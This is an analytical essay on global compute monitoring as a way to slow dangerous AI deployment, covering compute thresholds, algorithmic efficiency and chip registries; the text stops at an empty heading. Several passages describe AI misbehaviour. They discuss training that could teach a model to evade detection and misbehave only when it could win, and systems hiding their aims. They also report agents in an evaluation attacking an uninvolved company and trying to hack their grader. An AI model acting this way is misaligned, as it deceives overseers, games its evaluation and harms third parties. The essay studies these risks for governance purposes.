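# Global compute monitoring as a way to slow the incautious deployment of dangerous AI

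## The deployment problem and the idea of global monitoring

Global compute monitoring is a proposed way to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments would track the specialised chips and data centres that powerful AI systems need, look for projects likely to produce a dangerous system, and stop them before they do harm. No worldwide regime of this kind exists. The nearest model is how states monitor one another's nuclear programmes.

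The argument for global compute monitoring begins with a dilemma that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls the deployment problem. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a developer that is close to building extremely powerful AI and cannot be sure that the result will be safe. If it builds and uses the system as fast as it can, it may cause a global catastrophe. If it holds back, someone less careful may rush ahead instead. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which every runner wants to be ahead, anyone who runs too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger all the runners, including the careful ones.

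### What the dilemma assumes

Karnofsky assumes three premises that he has argued for elsewhere. One is that transformative AI may arrive soon, meaning that systems able to automate everything humans do to advance science and technology may be developed this century. Without that premise, the dilemma would be less urgent, because researchers would have decades to work on safety, diplomats could build institutions at their usual pace, and a careful developer could delay for a year with little risk of being overtaken. Events since 2022 have made the premise more plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he is hardly neutral, though he was arguing for a slowdown.

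Another premise is misalignment risk, a serious chance that such systems end up with goals their makers did not intend and defeat humanity in pursuing them. Without this risk, powerful AI would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, since people could use an obedient system to attack others or seize power. But who builds it first would then matter more than how carefully they do it, and monitoring would be much like ordinary arms control, aimed at people with bad intentions.

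The remaining premise, ambiguity, is that it may be hard to tell whether a given system is misaligned, partly because of how developers train it. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* explains that if developers penalise bad behaviour whenever they catch it, and trust the system once the bad behaviour stops, they could train it to evade detection patiently and misbehave only when it could win. A clean test record would then be weak evidence that the system is aligned. A trustworthy test would resolve most of the dilemma, because few developers would knowingly release a system that was likely to kill them too. The smaller problem of developers willing to gamble would remain.

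Ambiguity probably matters most for monitoring, since inspectors face it just as developers do. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one of its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined Anthropic and led the work on the policy that the post defends, calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects developers to stay in it for a long time. That case concerned misuse by people, and good evidence should be even harder to get about a system that might be hiding its aims.

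### Action risk, inaction risk and containment

Karnofsky sorts companies and governments into cautious actors, who take misalignment risk very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. A cautious developer has to weigh action risk, the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that someone else's system causes one while the developer holds back.

In theory, he notes, a developer should deploy if the risk of not doing so is greater than the risk of doing so. The comparison is easy to get wrong, because deploying a system does not make everyone else's projects vanish. Write *a* for the action risk, *r* for the inaction risk, and *s* for the chance that others cause a catastrophe even though the developer went ahead and used its system to help prevent one. Going ahead carries a total risk of *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and holding back carries a risk of *r*.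 Going ahead is safer only if

*a* < (*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

If, for illustration, *r* is 20% and *s* is 15%, the developer should deploy only if its own system has less than about a 6% chance of causing disaster. A developer that put that chance at 10% and deployed because 10 is less than 20 would raise the total risk from 20% to 23.5%. In practice nobody can measure any of these quantities, which leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking. Still, the inequality shows that monitoring would act on *r* and *s*. If it cut *r* to 5% and *s* to 4%, the 6% threshold would drop to about 1%, and "someone worse will do it anyway" would become a much weaker excuse for deploying.

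Karnofsky hopes that cautious actors can, at any given time, collectively "contain" incautious ones. Containment includes stopping the deployment of a misaligned system, for example by shutting down a project before it finishes, and preventing a system that is already running from causing a catastrophe, for example by repairing the security holes it would exploit. Monitoring mostly helps to stop deployments, though early warning would also help to limit harm. He adds that cautious actors may need powerful AI of their own to do this, so if they abstained completely, incautious actors could be left with the stronger systems. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it would also be welcome to a company that wanted to keep developing powerful AI anyway.

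### A careful developer that is wrong

The split between cautious and incautious developers is based on attitude, but a cautious developer can still build something dangerous. Remmelt (2026), in *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?*, lists the premises an AI company needs to justify continuing. They include the claims that "bad guys" will keep scaling up AI whatever happens and that "good guys" are developing it to keep humanity safe. The justification therefore depends heavily on the company being right to count itself among the "good guys".

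In 2026, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the software grading them. Amodei warns against treating this as the failure of one company, since similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's leadership at least professes concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that the frontier needs pacing. Judged by attitude, both OpenAI and Anthropic could claim to be cautious.

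Developers also have a financial incentive to judge their own systems safe. Karnofsky conceded in 2022 that a developer will easily be biased towards thinking its own systems safer than other people's. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain capability lines would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Writing from inside the company just over three years after his first comment, Karnofsky reported enormous pressure to find that the lines had not been crossed, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lists the same incentive among the company's own reasons for changing the policy.

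So it would be a mistake for a monitoring body to sort developers by how worried they sound. It would have to examine the projects themselves, including the cautious ones. Karnofsky's account of monitoring allows for this because it covers every case of someone building a dangerous system, "whether purposefully or unwittingly".

### Chips, training and deployment

Outsiders can observe the machinery an AI developer uses, even though they cannot observe how cautious the developer is. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes mainly from AI chips. These processors are built for the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI systems need, and their owners install them by the thousand in data centres. Each of these operations is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job. The H100, a widely used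 chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in AI work. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of that peak perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model, including later rounds in which the model learns by trial and reward. Its output is a set of numbers called weights. Training can be very expensive, but copying the weights is cheap, so a thief who obtains them has more or less stolen the system. Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it.

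Deployment means putting a system to use, whether or not the public has access to it. A company has deployed its best model once it uses that model to help design the next one. Monitoring that began only at product launch would miss this internal use, and it would have missed the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

### Two claims for global monitoring

Karnofsky uses "global monitoring" to mean worldwide, state-led efforts to identify and prevent incautious projects racing to deploy dangerous AI. It is one of six directions he recommends to cautious actors, along with alignment research, threat assessment, avoiding races, selective information sharing, and the defensive deployment of safe systems.

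He claims that global monitoring could "take the teeth out of the threat" if done reliably enough, and that a partial version could buy time.

The claim about reliable monitoring is close to true by definition, since a regime that finds and stops every dangerous project prevents the harm those projects would do. The difficulty is in monitoring "reliably enough", because in the minefield picture one missed project could cause a disaster. The claim about buying time is more modest and easier to believe, but it depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He thinks today's models offer a great deal to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a monitoring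 regime that misses some projects is worth more now than it would have been when Karnofsky proposed monitoring.

### From company promises to state intelligence

Karnofsky also sketches how monitoring might come about:

- People develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
- The leading companies commit themselves not to build or deploy a system that is dangerous by those tests. (His precedent is a 2018 statement by Google ruling out AI for weapons.)
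- Newer companies come under soft pressure to do likewise, because a refusal puts off investors and potential employees.
- Governments write similar principles into regulation and enforceable treaties.
- States look for dangerous projects themselves, through regulation and even overseas operations.

For the last step, he points to nuclear weapons. The United States watches for signs of other countries' weapons programmes without asking permission, and might try to stop one by threatening sanctions, using cyberwarfare or even launching a military attack. It could treat an AI project the same way if the project used huge amounts of compute and volunteered no information about its safety practices. This is one of his main hopes if the situation becomes dire, although he grants that governments might have to take drastic action based on limited information.

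By late 2026 the early steps look less secure than the sketch requires. The tests run into the grey zone. Karnofsky helped design the main experiment in company commitments. In 2023 he worked with METR, which evaluates AI systems, on the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states what safeguards must be in place before it goes further. Anthropic adopted one, but in February 2026 it moved away from the implied promise to pause even if others did not. Its reason was almost exactly inaction risk. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

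In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and METR's original text did contain an escape clause for developers whose rivals rushed forward. More relevant here, Karnofsky now expects that no frontier company will slow down significantly because of a policy like this. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an older passage with a similar worry about regulation, that responsible actors might comply while irresponsible ones rush ahead, and that complete enforcement "seems extremely hard".

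Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising legislation amounts to a requirement to have one of these policies, and that nothing close to passing would force a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, goes further, proposing a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, alongside risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. There has been less progress between states. Amodei welcomes American steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline falls far short of a treaty. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected the call to slow down and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold China back.

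### Seeing, checking and stopping

"Global monitoring" in Karnofsky's sense includes several activities that require different powers. Monitoring in the narrow sense means finding out, for example, that a data centre exists, how much electricity it draws or who bought its chips, and it may not require the owner's consent. Verification means checking a claim, usually with the developer's cooperation. For example, an inspector might check a developer's declaration that ten thousand chips are only running inference for customers. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have the access of employees, much as some bank supervisors do, would carry out verification. Enforcement means stopping a project, whether by a court order, a halt to chip deliveries or sabotage. A state may be able to monitor a foreign project well but have no acceptable way to stop it.

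How much enforcement a regime needs depends on what the developers want. GovAI describes Anthropic's case for its new policy as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the developers do and a company that slows down alone falls behind. If the others would gladly slow down too, verification could be most of what a regime needs, since each would hold back once it could see the rest doing so. Karnofsky emphatically rejects the idea that the industry is this willing. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says that too many players do not believe in the risks, or perhaps do not care, and would welcome Anthropic's departure. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the field, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

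Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion because it makes working at a frontier company easier to defend, and his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. There is also some newer evidence against him. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal. But expressing support commits them to little, and the American and Chinese reactions fit Karnofsky's account better. Both kinds of actor probably exist. Verification can reassure those who would like to slow down, but it can't detect a developer who never made a promise to check. To find that developer, Karnofsky suggests looking for heavy use of compute.

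## What computing power reveals about an AI project

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to govern. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects that fill buildings, draw electricity and come from very few factories.

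The argument for monitoring compute assumes that powerful AI requires a great many chips and that outsiders can find, count and withhold them. Both assumptions have held up fairly well since 2024. Inferring that a project is dangerous because it uses a lot of compute is much less reliable, and it becomes less reliable every year.

### Why powerful AI takes so many chips

According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold over 13 years. Chips' performance per dollar improved much more slowly, so developers mostly increased compute by buying more chips. They kept doing so because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", smooth curves that show a model's error on its training task falling as compute rises. The curves are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can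 appear suddenly.

The computing power used for the largest training runs is still growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that this year's frontier runs take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier come mainly from more training compute, and that better techniques matter most below it. This suggests that a developer would struggle to reach the frontier through clever techniques alone. Developing such techniques may also require big clusters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities recently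 improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. This does not fit well with the fivefold trend, and it suggests that outsiders can learn somewhat less from the size of a single run than they could in 2023.

### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated

Sastry and colleagues base the feasibility of compute governance on four properties. One is detectability, which comes from the size of the hardware. In 2024 they described AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, drawing up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Their example cluster of 20,000 H100s drew about 25 megawatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, finishing a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 96,000 H100s and some 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. The Stargate consortium has announced a target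 of 10 gigawatts by 2029, 400 times the 2024 example, although *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites reports that Stargate has shifted partly towards leasing existing capacity.

The biggest projects have become easier to see, but there are still ways to hide them. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, though Sastry and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this with an AI supercomputer. Developers might also learn to spread training over many small sites. Even when a data centre is visible, a satellite image doesn't show what the chips inside are computing.

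Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The holder can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can have the same computing power. Algorithms are much harder to restrict. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A monitoring body can deny a state chips it has not yet received, but it has much less power over those already installed, because whoever has a chip controls whether it runs.

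Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for the skill of a research team. Sastry and colleagues' conclusion that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" is true of hardware but too optimistic about how it is used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, acknowledge that no standard method existed for measuring even the compute that went into a single model.

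The supply chain is concentrated because advanced chips are very hard to make. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. A monitoring body could therefore start by counting the output of a few factories. New entrants may eventually reduce this concentration, but slowly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* reports that the Terafab venture, which aims for a terawatt of capacity a year, had made announcements but had not broken ground as of May 2026.

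### From chips to FLOP

A short formula turns a count of chips into an amount of computing:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time.

The third term, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. For example, 100,000 chips running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second in total, so they reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

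Someone who knows how many chips an owner has and how long they have been running can also use the formula to calculate the most that the owner could have computed. Ten thousand of the same chips would need about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a thousand would need almost eight years. An inspector who is sure that a company has only a thousand chips can therefore be fairly sure that the company is not about to finish a run of that size.

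The result is only an upper limit, though, and doesn't show how the owner used the chips. In a year, the cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP or well over a hundred of 10^25, or it could serve customers and do no training at all. Peak speed also varies, because a chip performs more operations per second when it calculates with less precise numbers, and developers increasingly train that way. A rule stated in FLOP therefore has to specify which operations count.

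### How fast the requirement falls

Regulators have mostly used compute to set thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler list several reasons for using training compute: it correlates with capability and risk, it is inexpensive to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning trade secrets.

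A model's danger depends on what it can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens range from about 3x to 60x a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all measuring how well a model predicts text, to separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This covers only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this result with two similar ones.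 In image recognition, the required compute halved every nine months. For open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, the price of reaching a fixed test score fell about 3x a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

A different method gives about 6x. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

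*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much a developer gains by scaling up, and *b* is the quality of the recipe, meaning the algorithms and data. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and only three families were usable, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on *k*. Llama 2 alone gives 4x and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, while the full range runs from 1x to 50x. The analysis also excludes distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs.

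The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level on an index of ten tests, the essay fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with the least training compute at the time. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average. The analysis includes distilled models and improvements made after pre-training.

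The individual lines range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. In the discussion below the full essay, a critic argued that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had inflated the result. The essay's author removed them and again got a median of 16x, with an average of 44x, and the critic withdrew that claim. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests, but he agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up. His central estimate for the following year was a fall of roughly 13x, and the essay's author forecast 20x.

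In one comparison from the essay, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. The newer model also produced many more words of reasoning per answer, which increased the compute needed to run it and offset some of the saving in training.

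Epoch AI reviewed most of these numbers and guesses 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". That seems about right.

For a monitoring regime, catch-up is usually the more relevant rate, because the incautious developer of concern is often a follower. But catching up depends on having a leader, since followers learn from its outputs, its published methods and the knowledge that such a system is possible. If a regime stopped the first dangerous system, nobody could distil it, and the compute needed to build one independently would probably fall at closer to the slower rates.

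### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will take 10^26/*g*^2 FLOP in two years. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of peak, it would take to finish in 90 days.

| Yearly fall | FLOP needed in two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Power, without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | 41 MW |
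| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 4.6 MW |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.1 MW |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^23 | 130 | 160 kW |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 | 11 kW |

If the compute required falls 3x a year, the project still needs thousands of chips and a large power connection, while at 16x a year it fits in a large room. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators have to keep lowering the threshold for the clusters they monitor, and that dangerous training eventually moves onto clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. One H100 performs a little over 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would come within its reach after about eight years at 3x, five at 6x, and just over three at 16x.

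These extrapolations may overstate what small clusters will be able to do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the benefit of better methods depended on scale. At the performance level of a model trained with 10^15 FLOP, the innovations it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 compared with an older type of neural network. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the reduction is more than 20,000-fold. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from a single change, the switch to the transformer design that most language models now use. If this holds generally, someone with nine chips would gain much less from the newest methods than the headline rate implies, and a threshold might last for years and then fail suddenly after one big discovery. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP,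 so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are ordinary by current standards. Heim and Koessler explain that a regulator may therefore have reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It may lower the threshold because algorithms have improved. It may raise it if there is evidence that the models covered pose little risk, or to reduce the burden on smaller developers once they can afford runs of that size.

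### Capability without a large training run

Even a threshold set at the right level can miss some ways to obtain a capable system, such as training by trial and reward after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended not counting this training, since the compute for later fine-tuning was usually about 1% of pre-training compute and, in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, about 14%. That advice is now outdated. The MIRI essay names Grok 4 as a model that used a lot of compute after pre-training, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. Lawmakers can fix the definition by counting all training, but inspectors would then have to distinguish reward-based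 training from ordinary inference.

A developer can also use compute when running a model, by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with enough inference, though it offers this as a possibility, not a measurement. It also finds that every existing threshold regime uses only training compute, not inference, to trigger duties. Heavy inference still occupies chips, so a body that counts chips would see the capacity for it. But a single dangerous task may use too little compute to notice. The MIRI essay cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

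Distillation lets a developer skip much of the work by training a small model on a stronger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models may keep a developer below a regulatory threshold. Distillation mostly helps developers who are behind the leaders, because someone still has to build the stronger model.

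Published or stolen weights are the hardest case for compute monitoring, because whoever obtains them needs no training compute. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate in the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. A monitoring body could see almost nothing at that scale. Monitoring compute can give warning while a developer is preparing or training a system, but once the weights have spread, information about the original training run doesn't show who has the system.

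### Thresholds in law

The best-known American threshold was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have used a training cost threshold of $100 million. A threshold in dollars becomes outdated even faster than one in FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware delivers about 1.5x more compute per dollar each year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, this means a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $5 million two years later.

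*Beyond Training* describes the European Union's rules as the most concrete compute-threshold rules now in force. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. An explanatory recital in the act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so the total includes some of the compute that a narrower definition would miss. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

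Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the act in July, but the changes did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

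The act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that lets it change details of a law. The process has proved slow. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was on the Commission's list for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The largest runs of 2026 already use about 30 times the threshold. A worldwide regime would need to revise its thresholds faster, even with rival governments arguing over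 every revision.

### What a compute screen is good for

Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges their purpose. They want compute to be an initial filter that brings a project to a regulator's attention. Tests of the model would then determine what safeguards it needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a similar reason for using thresholds in law, describing them as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

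Hooker is right that a compute threshold cannot reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones. Two runs of 10^26 FLOP can look identical from outside even if one produces a dependable assistant and the other a system that hides its aims. The amount of compute doesn't show what a developer trained its model to do, how well it guards the weights, or whether it would stop if something went wrong. A small run isn't necessarily safe either. Sastry and colleagues warn about specialised models that have dangerous capabilities but need little compute.

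Compute works better as a filter, especially for finding projects that aim to surpass all existing systems. These projects still need enormous clusters and are few enough that inspectors could examine each one. The filter works least well on followers, who can copy, distil or steal what the leaders have built.

A regime could also monitor computing capacity directly, which would make it less dependent on the size of any one training run. Besides its threshold for models, the American order required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners used them for. Such a rule covers reward-based training and heavy inference as well as pre-training, and a developer can't avoid it by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. However, the monitoring body must know where the chips are.

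## Finding and counting the world's AI chips

A monitoring body can follow chips from the factory onwards, or it can search for undeclared data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends doing both but relying mainly on following the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, of which probably only a small fraction hold AI chips, while the most advanced chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. A missing chip is also hard to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer hardware and, unlike uranium, it emits no radiation that would reveal it.

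Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to hide a project. A method that fails against such a government might still catch a company.

### From factory to disposal

The count starts at the fabrication plant, where inspectors would record how many AI chips leave production and log an identity for each. From then on the books have to balance:

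chips produced = chips at declared sites + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed + missing chips.

The monitoring body can work out how many chips are missing by subtraction, provided it knows about every factory. Scher and Thiergart think it could know about them all, at least for some years, because a secret factory would need critical equipment such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which inspectors could also track. They are less sure this would last if highly capable AI helped someone find another way to make chips.

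A finished chip usually passes through several companies, which package it, build it into a server and sell it on. A chain of custody requires each holder to sign the chip out and the next holder to sign it in. If a shipment disappears on the way, the two records won't match, and investigators will know which companies to question.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends including controls of this sort in Plan A, its proposed deal to delay superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises the chip rules, under which factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell. Some critics called this a "global panopticon". The essay replies that American law already treats the makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax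 similarly, and that Xanax is still cheap. That seems a fair answer about the paperwork, but it is less reassuring about leakage, since plenty of prescription drugs reach people without a prescription.

At the data centre, the operator would enter its chips and their location in a central registry. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a registry as high and think it would take less than a year to develop. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The sample can be small. If 1% of the chips on the list are absent, an inspector who checks *n* of them at random finds at least one gap with a probability of about

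1 − 0.99^*n*,

which reaches 95% at about 300 chips, even at a site that lists 100,000. The inspector has to choose the sample, though, and the operator must not be able to copy one chip's identity onto another.

An inspection shows only where the chips are that day. To stop owners from moving them between inspections, Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and perimeter controls, citing nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for such close monitoring. They also suggest gathering chips into fewer buildings, while letting companies keep ownership and use them remotely. All of this can be done with existing technology. The difficulty is getting governments to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities.

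Chips that report their own location could make inspections less intrusive. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined state.

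A November 2024 estimate put secure location checks at least two years away. A quicker option would enclose the AI chip and a separate, simpler security processor in a tamper-proof case that disables the chip if someone opens it. The rough guess for this option was one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting. A year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported that many verification technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. A regime that had to start soon would therefore depend on inspectors and paperwork.

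Resale could make chips harder to track, since a well-known cloud company may sell them to a buyer nobody has heard of. The seller would have to record the new owner in the registry, and under Plan A it would need permission before selling. Disposal needs as much care, because an owner could report old chips as scrapped but sell them instead, and the registry's totals would still balance. Inspectors would have to witness the destruction or collect the remains. Old chips would be good enough for a project whose main concern is to stay hidden, even if they no longer interest companies at the frontier.

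### Chips already sold

A registry that started tomorrow would begin with a large gap in its records of existing chips. Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips already exist, and they knew of no central tracking beyond uncertain public estimates. A 1% error in the records would leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for out of every million sold before the registry opened.

Investigators looking for AI chips already in use would naturally start with sales records, because only a few companies design and sell most of these chips. Governments could require owners to declare what they hold, and investigators could compare the declarations with the sales. Technicians can fit the tamper-proof case to a chip already in service, which would help keep it under control, but they have to find the chip first. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that governments would be less reliable at bringing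 old chips into the system than at controlling new ones at the factory.

This problem shrinks relative to the world's stock of chips as new ones are made. If the stock doubled every year, chips sold before the registry opened would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But the missing chips would still exist, and better algorithms would let them do more each year. The later the registry opens, the more of them there will be. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and every chip sold without a record before then would have to be traced.

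### Looking for undeclared sites

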